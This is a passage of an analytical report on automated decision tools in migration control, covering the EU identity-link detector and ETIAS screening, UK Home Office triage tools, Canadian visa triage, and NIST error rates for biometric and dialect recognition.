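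Guards will be under pressure to hurry, because twelve hours is a long time to wait in an airport. A yellow link only shows them that there is a conflict and doesn't recommend a decision. The main evidence is the fingerprint match, which a border guard has no practical way of checking by eye.

### What follows from a link

Neither a yellow nor a red link is a ground for refusing entry, and the regulation bars any legal consequence that derives solely from a red link. The border guard must apply the ordinary entry conditions and may take into account the identity or passport data behind the link. In practice, the distinction depends on the guard, who will probably not start the assessment with an open mind after seeing that a colleague in another country has already found identity fraud.

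More authorities can also see a red link than the other kinds. Any authority with access to at least one of the systems can see that the link exists and look up the identity data behind it to combat identity fraud. The repository stores the new data in the same file as the data it is linked to. This makes sense when one person has two names. But a red link can also mean that two different people have used the same passport, one of them without the right to. As worded, the rule would then put a passport theft victim's data in the same file as the thief's.

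A person who knows about a link can ask the competent authority of any member state to correct it, but someone who doesn't know about the link can't use this right. If another state was responsible for the manual check, the state that received the request must contact it within seven days. The responsible state then has 30 days to examine the data, or 45 if it extends the deadline. The person should have a reply within 45 days, or 60 with an extension. An authority that refuses to correct the data must explain why in a written decision and tell the person how to challenge it.

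### When two identities count as similar

Whether a link is white or yellow determines whether an official reviews it. The regulation lists matching fingerprints with "similar" personal details under both colours. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/333* (2023) resolves this conflict by making such links white, and it defines "similar".

Names count as similar if they differ by a known transliteration, one inserted, deleted or substituted character, two swapped letters or words, a hyphen, or a cut-off ending. They also count as similar if someone entered the first name as the surname. Dates of birth can differ by a swapped day and month, a conversion from another calendar, or one character. The old and new names of a country or city also count as similar, but sex must match exactly.

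The Commission said it wanted to limit the number of yellow links because each one burdens the traveller and the authority. That is a good reason, since without such rules officials would spend much of their time on spelling variants, and people with names in Arabic or Cyrillic script would face most of the delays. But officials do not have to review any of the differences that the rules allow.

The rule on dates of birth is the riskiest. A young man might tell a Eurodac registration officer that he was born in 2009, while his old visa record says 2003. The dates differ by one character, so the detector creates a white link if everything else matches, even though the difference determines whether the asylum authority treats him as a child. An officer with access to both records can still notice the difference, but the link will not prompt anyone to ask about it.

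The European Parliament rejected an earlier version of these rules by 353 votes to 336, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. Agence Europe reported in January 2022 that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, regretted the vote. The Commission adopted the replacement in July 2022. It contains an exhaustive list of rules, which eu-LISA turns into an algorithm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/327* extended the comparison, from March 2026, to the names and other personal details in Eurodac.

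The 2023 rules also require logs of each link's colour before and after a manual check. With these logs, eu-LISA could calculate how many yellow links officials turn red, and therefore how often the detector's warnings lead to a finding of abuse. If it published the figures by nationality, outsiders could see whether the spelling rules work worse for some groups. However, the logs expire after a year, and eu-LISA could not use them to work out how many of the automatic white links were wrong.

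### Bad data in a joined system

Joining databases makes errors easier to find, but it also helps them spread. When the databases were separate, if a clerk stored one applicant's fingerprints under another's name, the mistake affected only that system. Now the detector may expose the mistake by creating a yellow link, but an official who trusts the fingerprints may then replace it with a red link that authorities across Europe can see.

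To control data quality, the regulation requires records to meet minimum standards before they enter the shared components. eu-LISA runs automated checks and reports problems to the member states, and the Commission evaluates the states' performance each year. States with problems must submit an action plan. The Commission sends its evaluation to Parliament, the Council, the data protection authorities and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

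These checks should catch a smudged fingerprint or an impossible date, but they will not catch a clear fingerprint stored in the wrong person's file. Catching that error depends on officials being willing to doubt a match and on travellers getting the chance to object.

### How ETIAS will screen travellers

ETIAS makes more use of automated decisions than the detector does, because it can approve people without any human review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out the procedure:

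1. The traveller fills in an online form with personal and passport details, place of residence, level of education and occupation. It also asks about serious convictions, stays in conflict zones and orders to leave a country.
2. The central system compares the application with other databases. The amending rules reproduced by EU Monitor list the EES, VIS, SIS, Eurodac, ECRIS-TCN and Europol data, and the system also searches Interpol's records of stolen and suspect travel documents. It then applies a watchlist and a set of screening rules.
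3. If nothing produces a hit, the system issues the authorisation automatically.
4. If there is a hit, staff of the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, check within 12 hours whether the data really concern the applicant. If they don't, the system issues the authorisation.
5. If the data do concern the applicant, or if doubts remain, the application goes to the ETIAS National Unit of a member state, where an officer decides.

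The officer must refuse the application if SIS lists the passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or lists an entry ban against the applicant. For any other hit, the officer assesses the risk and may ask for documents or hold an interview. If the officer does neither, the applicant should have a decision within 96 hours. The officer must state the grounds for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal in the country that issued it.

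ETIAS applicants give no fingerprints, so the system searches the other databases for them by name, date of birth and passport number. This makes false matches with namesakes more likely, and the Central Unit checks hits to remove such matches. A person who gets a new passport in a new name may produce no hit, in which case no official will read the application.

#### The screening rules

The screening rules identify people who resemble a group the EU considers risky, even if no database contains adverse information about them. The regulation describes the rules as an algorithm that enables profiling. The Commission defines the risks, partly from statistics on overstaying and refusals of entry. The Central Unit then turns these risks into indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

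The regulation forbids indicators that rely solely on sex or age, or that use information revealing ethnic origin, religion or several other protected characteristics. But it permits nationality and city of residence, which in many places correlate closely with ethnic origin. If border guards question one nationality more closely and refuse more of its members, the refusals will also make that nationality look riskier in the data, which could lead to more refusals.

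A profile can correctly identify a group that overstays more often and still be wrong about nearly everyone who fits it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one traveller in 1,000 overstays, and that the rate in a certain group is ten times as high, or one in 100. A rule that flags everyone in that group would flag 99 people who will leave on time for every one who won't.

The legislators evidently saw this danger. When a screening rule produces a hit, the officer must assess the application individually and may never refuse it automatically. The EU Court has stressed the same principle for the screening of air passengers. An officer who overrides the hit issues the authorisation and, if doubt remains, can add a flag that recommends a closer check at the border. The flag is fairer than a refusal, but it gives a cautious officer an easy way to pass the decision to the border guard, who then meets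 a traveller who has already been flagged.

### What was running in December 2026

The Council of the EU's *Eurodac* page, last revised in July 2026, lists SIS, VIS and the EES alongside the new Eurodac, and ECRIS-TCN and ETIAS as still to come. Eurodac is already connected to the search portal, the repository and the matching service. Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* reports that eu-LISA was still connecting Eurodac to the multiple-identity detector in June.

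Under the 2019 regulation, the detector also cannot start until the ETIAS Central Unit has compared the biometric data already in the systems and officials have resolved every yellow link that results. The regulation allows a year for this, with possible extensions. The number of old visa records with misspelt names may greatly affect how long the work takes.

Biometric Update reports that a fault during a scheduled update disrupted Eurodac in several countries at its launch in June. An EU spokesman called glitches on a new system's first day normal, which is reasonable, but a registration officer who cannot search Eurodac cannot tell whether it holds a match.

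The EES has had more serious trouble. It started in October 2025 and has been fully operational in 29 countries since 10 April 2026 (allAfrica, *Tunisie*, 2026). By July, airports and airlines were asking the EU to suspend it because of queues. The EU refused, but acknowledged problems at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*, 2026). A grace period ended on 6 September, but nine member states received permission to delay full enforcement (Corry, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time*, 2026). In October, the EU's home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, blamed the member states for the problems (Yıldırım, *AB'den havalimanlarındaki EES aksaklıklarına ilişkin üye ülkelere eleştiri*, 2026).

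ETIAS is late partly as a result. The EU had planned to start it in late 2026, and Corry's *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (2026) attributed the August postponement to technical failures in the EES. In mid-November, Вечер's *ЕУ СÈ УШТЕ НЕМА ДАТУМ* (2026), a Macedonian news report, gave 2027 as the expected year but said there was still no date.

The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) reported in August that the EES had registered more than 160 million entries and exits, according to Commission figures. Border guards had refused entry more than 50,000 times, including to over 1,500 people whom the Commission described as a serious security risk. By late September, the Commission's totals had reached 210 million crossings and 70,000 refusals, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao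 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). That is about one refusal for every 3,000 crossings.

The headline about blocked threats overstates the effect of the Entry/Exit System (EES). Border guards could refuse entry and check alerts in the Schengen Information System (SIS) long before the EES existed, and the Commission's figures do not separate people identified because of the new system from people guards would have stopped anyway. The figures also do not show how many travellers were delayed by false matches. A fair test would compare the number of refusals for each reason before and after the launch, and count the fingerprint and face matches that officers rejected.

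## British, Canadian and US tools that sort cases and recommend actions

When a yellow link shows that two records conflict, the border guard decides what to do next. Some agencies also use software that recommends the next step. Britain's immigration ministry, the Home Office, has one tool that picks the cases enforcement officers should work on and another that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS tag. A third selects couples for investigation before they can marry. Canada sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automates part of the assessment for the simplest ones. In the United States, software has mainly helped officers organise files, but in June 2026 the government promised to automate more of the work.

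### Choosing the next case

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches Home Office records for people whose cases seem ready for some action and lists them in order of priority, each with a recommendation. According to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024), the tool dates from 2019–2020 and covers children as well as adults. In November 2024 the Home Office was using it for removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

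*Decision notice* (2024) gives the most detailed official description of IPIC. In it, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information, ruled on a request for documents about the tool. IPIC runs on business rules, each of which includes or excludes records according to fixed conditions and recommends an action for those that remain. For example, a hypothetical rule might select people whose last appeal failed more than three months ago and who have a valid passport and no pending application, then recommend that an officer consider arranging their return. Managers can narrow the results to suit current priorities. Home Office staff write the rules, and the software does not learn from past decisions.

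The Home Office wants officers to spend their time on cases instead of searching for the next suitable record. This is reasonable, and a rule that selects records can also help the people whose cases they are by finding a file that nobody has opened for years.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the tool through freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* lists data on detention, health, vulnerabilities and GPS monitoring among the inputs. Its later analysis, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), adds nationality, criminal convictions and links to other people who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. The group reports that the recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referral to other government departments.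 Users can filter the cases, for example by nationality or location.

The Home Office and its critics disagree about which decisions the tool influences. The Home Office told the regulator that it does not use IPIC's rules to decide applications to enter or stay, removal directions, or the grant and conditions of bail. Privacy International found that the training materials refer to cases under the scheme for resident EU citizens, bail conditions and returns. Both could be right if IPIC proposes cases for an officer to look at and the officer makes the legal decision separately. The Commissioner, who had read the redacted passages, sided with the Home Office. Even so, the order of the list affects who faces removal first.

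### The acceptance screen

Samuel, an invented man, lost his asylum appeal last year. A clerk has attached another man's passport to his electronic file by mistake, so he meets the conditions of the invented rule. His case then goes through these steps:

1. IPIC puts Samuel on an officer's list and recommends that the officer consider his return.
2. The officer chooses "accept", meaning that the action is appropriate, or "reject", meaning that it is not.
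3. An officer who rejects the recommendation must write an explanation. An officer who accepts it does not have to write anything.
4. The officer can change either choice afterwards, but has longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.
5. After accepting, the officer still has to enter the action in the main casework system. Until then, nothing happens to Samuel.

Mistakes like the one in Samuel's file do occur. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which people appeared in the records with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A business rule applies its conditions to whatever the file contains, so a recommendation based on a mistaken identity looks like any other. The officer can catch the mistake only by opening the file and noticing that the passport photograph shows someone else.

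Privacy International argues that the screen pushes officers towards accepting recommendations. Explaining a rejection may take little extra effort. If each explanation takes two minutes, ten rejections a day add twenty minutes of work. That will hardly deter an officer who has spotted the wrong passport. The requirement to explain probably matters more in doubtful cases, when an officer with a long list still to get through would have to put into words a vague sense that the action is premature.

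Explanations of rejections can help the Home Office correct the data or the rule, for example when several officers write that a passport belongs to someone else. Explanations of acceptances would be useful too, because a wrong acceptance does more harm to the person than a wrong rejection, which leaves the case unchanged.

The longer period for changing a rejection may have a practical purpose. Once an officer has accepted a recommendation and entered the action, other staff may start work on it, and reversing it may need a different procedure. Even so, officers have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

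The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages officers to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also said that a person reviews every recommendation that would lead to a decision affecting an irregular migrant. The Commissioner accepted this account and found support for it in the user guides. However, the Commissioner was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of some documents, and was not checking how carefully officers read the cases.

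The Home Office says that IPIC is "not trained" and does no profiling. The person who requested the documents disputed this, citing an earlier Home Office view that the tool did amount to profiling. Fixed rules have an advantage over a trained model because anyone with access to a rule can see which conditions a person met, but they do not guarantee equal treatment. A manager who filters a list by nationality will direct enforcement at that nationality whether the software uses fixed rules or a trained model.

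Outsiders cannot check the rules because the Home Office keeps them secret. It argues that people could otherwise arrange their circumstances to give their cases a low priority. This argument is plausible for the filters and the list of obstacles to removal. It is less convincing for the types of action that IPIC recommends, because knowing that the tool proposes returns does not help anyone avoid being selected. The Commissioner allowed the Home Office to withhold all the remaining passages.

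### Reviewing a GPS tag

The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) applies business rules to a narrower task, reviewing the electronic monitoring of people on immigration bail. The Home Office has a legal duty to monitor some of these people electronically, chiefly those facing deportation, unless this would breach their human rights or be impractical. The device is either fitted, usually as an ankle tag, or non-fitted, meaning the person carries it. Officers review the monitoring every three months.

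The Home Office's *Immigration bail (accessible)*, official guidance in its December 2025 version, describes what the tool may recommend: whether a person outside detention is suitable for monitoring, and whether to consider moving someone between a fitted device, a non-fitted device and no device. The main inputs are:

- whether the person is an adult
- whether the Home Office has identified the person as a mentally disordered offender
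- how long the person has already spent on monitoring
- whether the person has complied with bail
- the risk of harm to the public

The tool derives the risk of harm from the person's offences, which the guidance sorts into four groups: low (illegal entry, bigamy), medium (theft, forgery), high (burglary, obstructing an immigration officer) and very high (rape, murder). The resulting harm score places the person in one of five tiers, each with an expected minimum time on each kind of device.

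| Tier | Harm score | Sentence | Fitted device | Non-fitted device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 or more | 15 years | 24 months | Indefinitely |
| 2 | 400–599 | 6 years | 12 months | 30 months |
| 3 | 250–399 | 4 years | 8 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 150–249 | 3 years | 8 months | 16 months |
| 5 | Under 150 | Under 3 years | 4 months | 16 months |

A single point can double the time someone can expect to spend on an ankle tag, from four months at a score of 149 to eight months at 150. A person with no convictions falls into tier 5 and so can still expect 20 months of monitoring in total.

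The published rules do not explain how offences are converted into points, so a lawyer cannot recalculate a client's score. In the list of offences, perjury appears in both the low and medium groups, and the high group includes "SRP (Somali Region Programme)", which reads like the name of a programme rather than an offence. The Home Office may have a sensible explanation for these entries, but an officer who saw only the final score would have no reason to ask for it.

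The Home Office describes the periods as indicative and allows them to vary with the person's compliance and the supply of devices. It repeats in the guidance that a human must make the decision. The officer may use the recommendation as a starting point but must consider vulnerabilities, the likelihood of reoffending or breaching bail, and anything else the Home Office knows. The officer may also do the review without the tool.

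Privacy International describes a narrower choice in practice, reporting that the tool lets the reviewer only accept or reject a recommendation and that the automatic harm score determines how long a person stays on each device. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer can weigh everything the guidance requires before accepting or rejecting. But an officer who only partly agrees, for example because they think the ankle tag should come off next month, has to reject the recommendation or set the tool aside.

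Approval rules add to the effort of removing a tag. The officer needs the agreement of at least a higher executive officer to change the device, but needs the agreement of at least a senior executive officer, one grade up, to end monitoring completely where the legal duty applies. There is a case for these rules, since the people concerned may have committed serious crimes.

The compliance data may be unreliable too. According to Privacy International, an unpublished policy treats any period when a tag loses contact as a breach of bail, and the tool uses these periods to assess compliance. Under the published guidance, the wearer normally gets ten days to explain a breach before an officer considers it. If the tool counts the breach immediately, a faulty battery could affect the recommendation before the wearer can explain it.

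In 2024, the Home Office told the regulator that IPIC's rules played no part in decisions on bail conditions, which include GPS tags. That can be literally true if the EMRT, which officers use for automated advice on tags, counts as a different product. But Privacy International reports that the Home Office relied on IPIC's data protection assessment instead of assessing the EMRT's risks separately, on the grounds that the two tools work in similar ways. A reader of the 2024 answer would also have wrongly concluded that officers made decisions on tags without automated advice.

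Both tools are now before the regulator, to which Privacy International complained in August 2025.

### Selecting couples for investigation

Unlike IPIC, the marriage tool uses criteria learned from past cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reports that the Home Office has screened marriages automatically since March 2015 and introduced the current version in April 2019. Its developers trained it with machine learning on marriage referrals from a three-year period. If officials in those years were quicker to suspect some nationalities than others, the tool may flag those nationalities more often.

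Registrars send the Home Office details of planned marriages that involve a non-European national. According to the book chapter *The Home Office Laboratory*, a Home Office tool then applies eight risk factors, including the couple's age difference, the trips they have taken together and their dealings with the registrar. It gives the case a red rating if officials should investigate whether the marriage is a sham, and a green rating if no investigation is needed. Over twelve months in 2019 and 2020, the Home Office received 16,600 notifications and investigated 1,299 (about 8 per cent).

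A red rating affects even couples who later convince the Home Office. According to *Written evidence (NTL0046)*, submitted to Parliament by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, the couple must supply more information and often have to attend an interview and accept home visits. If they refuse, they cannot marry.

The same submission draws on a graph in the Home Office's equality assessment, which shows that couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian nationality received red ratings at rates between 20 and 25 per cent, higher than for any other nationality. The assessment also raised the possibility of indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Shared travel is a plausible example, because a couple in a genuine relationship may have taken few trips together if one of them struggles to get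 visas.

Sham marriages could be more common in some groups, so a high rate of red ratings does not prove that the tool is wrong about a nationality. To test this, the Home Office could use its own records to compare how often investigations confirm the red ratings for each nationality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool gives red ratings to 200 couples of one nationality and 50 of another, and that investigators find 10 shams in each group. The ratings would be right for 5 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, which would suggest that the tool gave too many red ratings to the first. The comparison would not show how many shams the tool had rated green, because officials do not normally investigate those couples.

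Figures obtained by openDemocracy cover the whole marriage scheme, including referrals that officials sorted by hand before 2019. Of about 107,000 referrals, officials dropped 92,000 within the ordinary 28-day waiting period and extended the wait to ten weeks for the other 15,000 so they could investigate. They found 1,319 sham marriages, 1.2 per cent of all referrals. Even if all of these came from the investigated group, more than nine in ten investigations ended without a finding of sham. The authorities also deported 2,211 people after referrals, more than the number of sham marriages found, so the scheme seems to serve partly to find people without a right to stay.

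It is unclear whether an officer always reviews the rating before an investigation starts. The Public Law Project, a charity, argued in *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* that starting investigations without a manual review would contradict the Home Office's published policy and unlawfully delegate a decision to software. An officer who reviews a red rating can stop an unnecessary investigation, but one who first sees the case as an investigator has to carry it out. *New report*, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group in October 2026, lists both IPIC and the marriage tool as currently in use.

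### Visitor visas in Canada

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using trained models in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In 2022 it extended this to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. Federal rules require departments to publish an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates the risks of an automated system. IRCC's assessment for visitor visas sets out what the software may do.

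A visa decision has two parts. Eligibility depends on whether the applicant meets the conditions for a visit, including whether they are likely to leave on time. Admissibility depends on matters such as security, criminal record and health. The models learn patterns from officers' earlier decisions and sort new applications by complexity. In the most routine cases, the system can find the applicant eligible without an officer's review, and an officer then decides only on admissibility. The system cannot find anyone ineligible or recommend a refusal. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment.

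This design protects applicants from automated refusals, but sorting can still disadvantage them. A model trained on past approvals will label fewer cases as routine in groups that officers used to refuse, so people in those groups will wait longer.

Chinook, another IRCC tool, copies information from the department's main case system into a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet, so that an officer can read many applications in rows without opening each file. It also offers standard wording for refusals. IRCC says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and makes no recommendations. It can still influence decisions, because a bank balance fits into a spreadsheet cell more easily than a letter explaining where the money came from, and the standard wording lets an officer refuse an application without writing reasons specific to it.

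### Benefit applications in the United States

US Citizenship and Immigration Services decides applications for residence, work permits and asylum. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), included two tools for this work in its 2023 inventory of AI systems. One labels the pages of a digital file so that an officer can find documents such as a birth certificate. The other looks for passages that recur across different asylum applications, which may be a sign of fraud. Neither recommends granting or refusing an application. An officer still has to judge whether repeated text suggests fraud, because two honest applicants may have used the same interpreter or lawyer.

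The government has since announced a more ambitious plan, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). In June 2026 the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a congressional subcommittee that the first automated system would start within 30 days, beginning with the backlog in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme that protects some people who came to the country as children from deportation. Mullin justified the plan on economic grounds, saying, "Every one we delay affects our economy." It is unclear from his quoted remarks whether the system would check forms, sort cases or recommend decisions.

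Mullin also suggested a form that applicants could submit only after filling it in correctly. This would prevent many delays over missing signatures and dates, but the form's rules would replace an officer's judgment about whether to accept an incomplete application. Someone like Karim, who has no passport number to enter, could get stuck at that field with no officer to explain the situation to, unless the designers provided for people without papers.

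### How the designs compare

The British and Canadian tools differ in what they show the officer, what happens by default, how much work it takes to override them and what is recorded.

| Tool | What the officer sees | Default | Effort of an override | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIC | A ranked list of cases with recommended actions | No action until the officer accepts and enters it | A written explanation | Explanations of rejections |
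| EMRT | A recommendation on the device | Monitoring continues | The officer's own reasoning, and senior agreement to change the device or end monitoring | A full note of the review and an entry in the case system |
| Marriage tool | A red or green rating | Green: no investigation. Red: investigation | Depends on whether an officer reviews the rating first | Findings on the couples investigated |
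| Canadian triage models | A positive eligibility finding in routine cases | Routine applicants count as eligible | None in other cases, where the officer makes the full assessment | The officer's decision and notes |
| Chinook | Applicants' data in spreadsheet rows | None | None, since it recommends nothing | The decision and final notes, but not the working spreadsheet |

The default matters most when it harms the person and the officer has to do extra work to change it. That makes the EMRT the most worrying of these designs, even though its written guidance gives officers more discretion than the screen suggests. IPIC has a safer default, because no action follows if the officer does nothing. In Canada, a mistaken automatic finding favours the applicant, and an officer still checks admissibility before issuing a visa.

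The records also determine which mistakes an agency can find later. Every year, the Home Office checks a random sample of data from a feature or business rule in IPIC. This check may reveal a faulty rule, but it would not reveal that an officer had accepted the recommendation for Samuel's return without opening his file. Officers do not have to explain acceptances, so that officer's entry would look the same as one from a colleague who had spent half an hour on the case.

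## Accuracy tests of the matching tools

A clerk caused the error in Samuel's file by attaching the wrong passport to it. Matching software can also link a person to a stranger's record, and some tools do so far more often than others. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face and fingerprint matching on very large databases and publishes the error rates. The only published figures for BAMF's dialect software are the office's own, and the German government says no error rate exists for BAMF's name analysis.

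### Searching for a face

Developers send NIST their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs from US authorities. For its 2019 study of differences in accuracy between demographic groups, NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. These photographs are closer than studio portraits to what a migration agency collects.

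Testing a search takes two sets of people, some who are in the database and some who are not. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines an error rate for each:

- miss rate = the share of searches for people in the database that do not return their record with a score of at least *t*
- false alarm rate = the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone with a score of at least *t*

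These correspond to the false non-match rate and the false match rate, but they count whole searches instead of single comparisons.

NIST's largest test uses a database of 12 million people. Neurotechnology, a company that sells matching software, reports on an undated page titled *FRVT 1:N Identification* that the best algorithm had a miss rate of 0.12 per cent at a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. At these rates, it would miss 120 of every 100,000 people who were in the database and match 300 of every 100,000 who were not to a stranger. Neurotechnology's own algorithm had a miss rate of 0.65 per cent at the same false alarm rate.

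That figure fell to 0.13 per cent when NIST dropped the threshold and counted only whether the right person came first in the list. An agency can achieve this lower rate only if someone checks the top candidate from every search, including searches for people who have never registered.

Newer algorithms are more accurate. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in the 12-million test and in the visa–border test, which is closer to migration work. Its errors in the visa–border test had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 submission. The company chose which results to advertise, but NIST ran the tests. If one supplier's errors can fall that much in about a year, an agency's accuracy depends heavily on how old its software is. LiBiAs, BAMF's photograph assistant, could rank anywhere from near the top of NIST's list to far down it.

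Poor photographs remain a problem. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. The score gives a reviewer limited help, because a score of 0.93 does not mean a 93 per cent chance of a match and developers use different scales, some running from 300 to 10,000.

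### Different error rates for different people

To test for group differences in searches, NIST built a database of 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults and searched it with 858,098 photographs of the kind people submit with visa applications. It grouped people by sex and region of birth (Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia). None of the countries included is in the Middle East or North Africa, so the results do not directly cover applicants like Karim.

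With one algorithm, the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. NIST also highlights a result, apparently from a different algorithm, in which the rates stay within three times that of Eastern European women. An agency can therefore avoid much of the gap by choosing its algorithm carefully.

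Part of the gap comes from the makeup of the database. It contains 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman has about 3.4 times as many chances to match a stranger from her own group. Dividing the 200-fold gap by 3.4 leaves a factor of about 60, which comes from the algorithm. The database contains only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction raises their gap from 19-fold to roughly 50-fold. This calculation assumes that false matches occur mostly within a group and that each group has about the same number of photographs per person. It suggests that the algorithm was almost as bad at telling West African women apart as it was with East Asian women, although the published rates differ by a factor of ten.

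The same effect matters in an asylum database, where many people come from the same few countries. If an algorithm is less accurate for one of those nationalities, people of that nationality will face both more lookalikes and a higher error rate for each comparison.

False alarm rates also vary with age and sex. In an earlier test with 1.6 million people in the database, NIST set one algorithm's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for men aged 30 to 45. At that threshold, the rate was about 1 in 110 for women of the same age and about 1 in 33 for women in the worst age band. Verihubs, which sells identity checks, quotes a more extreme result from NIST's one-to-one tests. At a threshold where pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 falsely match once in 25,000 comparisons, pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 or over falsely match about once in 35.

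NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. Dim lighting hides detail in dark-skinned faces, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or very short people at an angle. An agency can reduce these errors with better cameras and better-trained staff. False matches occur even with perfect photographs, because the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. One possible reason is that its developers trained it on too few faces from those groups.

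### Why larger databases produce more false matches

A search compares one person with everyone in the database, so each additional record is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate for a single comparison is *f* and the database holds *N* other people, then:

- expected false matches per search = *N* × *f*
- chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

In its one-to-one tests of group differences, NIST sets the threshold so that *f* is 0.00003 for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The table applies this rate to databases of different sizes, on the assumption that everyone in them is similar to the applicant in these respects.

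| People in the database | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | Almost 100% |

A threshold that works well for comparing a traveller with a passport would produce too many false alarms to be useful for searching a national register. To keep the false alarm rate at 0.3 per cent when searching a database of 12 million people, the false match rate for each comparison has to be about 1 in 4 billion. This calculation is only a guide, because some search algorithms do more than compare the person with each record separately and sort the results. NIST has to measure the accuracy of those algorithms directly.

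The number of false matches also depends on the number of searches. Germany had 113,236 first-time asylum applications in 2025. At a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, searching for that many new people would wrongly match about 340 of them to someone else. The real number for LiBiAs could be much higher or lower because its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Fingerprints

NIST restarted its tests of fingerprint searches after a 13-year break. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reports that the tests cover index fingers alone, all ten fingers, and "4-4-2" prints, where a person presses down four fingers of each hand and then both thumbs. In the index-finger test, with 1.6 million images, the company Tech5 had a miss rate of 0.1 per cent at a false alarm rate of at most 0.1 per cent.

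Matching is more accurate with more fingers. Border posts commonly take 4-4-2 prints. With these, the company Identy had a miss rate of 0.01 per cent at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Identy joins NIST fingerprint biometrics performance evaluation with strong results*. That is a twelfth of the best miss rate for faces quoted above, at a stricter false alarm rate, although the databases differ. By May 2026, two companies had reached zero misses with 4-4-2 prints (Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*).

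An algorithm that misses no one in a test could still miss someone later. One that misses one person in 10,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 searches without a miss. Even so, these results justify the weight that Eurodac and BAMF give to fingerprints.

### Dialect recognition

Beck reports in a June 2026 Verfassungsblog article that BAMF puts DIAS's dialect recognition rate at "up to 85%". "Up to" suggests a best result rather than an average. The figure is slightly lower than the 87% that the German federal government gave for Arabic in November 2023.

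Earlier figures are more detailed. Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, an answer to parliament from August 2022, puts the rate for Arabic at about 80 per cent from 2017 to 2020 and about 85 per cent after BAMF first trained the models in 2021. It gives 73.07 per cent for Persian and Dari, and 77.7 per cent for Pashto. The government describes the Arabic measurements only as "overall tests" and does not say how many recordings BAMF used or where they came from.

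BAMF has since dropped Pashto, nine months after introducing it. Low accuracy does not obviously explain this, because the rate for Pashto was higher than the rates for Persian and Dari. BAMF also had 5,404 training recordings for Pashto, compared with 614 for Dari.

When asked for an error rate, BAMF said that none exists because a DIAS result is only an indication of origin (BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022)). Officers therefore have reason to use the result cautiously, but a recognition rate of 85 per cent still means that the software failed on 15 per cent of the test recordings.

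#### What linguists object to

Dirk Hovy, a computational linguist, doubts that anyone could build a set of recordings that captures how varied and changeable Arabic dialects are. Alexandra Keiner reports this objection in the German magazine FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) and adds that studies had found automatic language recognition reliable only with more than 50,000 samples, and even then not for closely related varieties. BAMF's Arabic models used between 1,158 recordings (Iraqi) and 6,680 (Levantine). The studies date from 2016, and speech technology has improved greatly since, but BAMF has not shown that DIAS has improved at the same pace.

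Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, BAMF's main supplier of recordings, raises a second objection. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he calls drawing clear lines between spoken Persian, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", though he stresses that he is no expert on these languages. The criticism fits Persian and Dari, which are varieties of one language, better than Pashto, which is a separate language. BAMF's own rates follow the same pattern.

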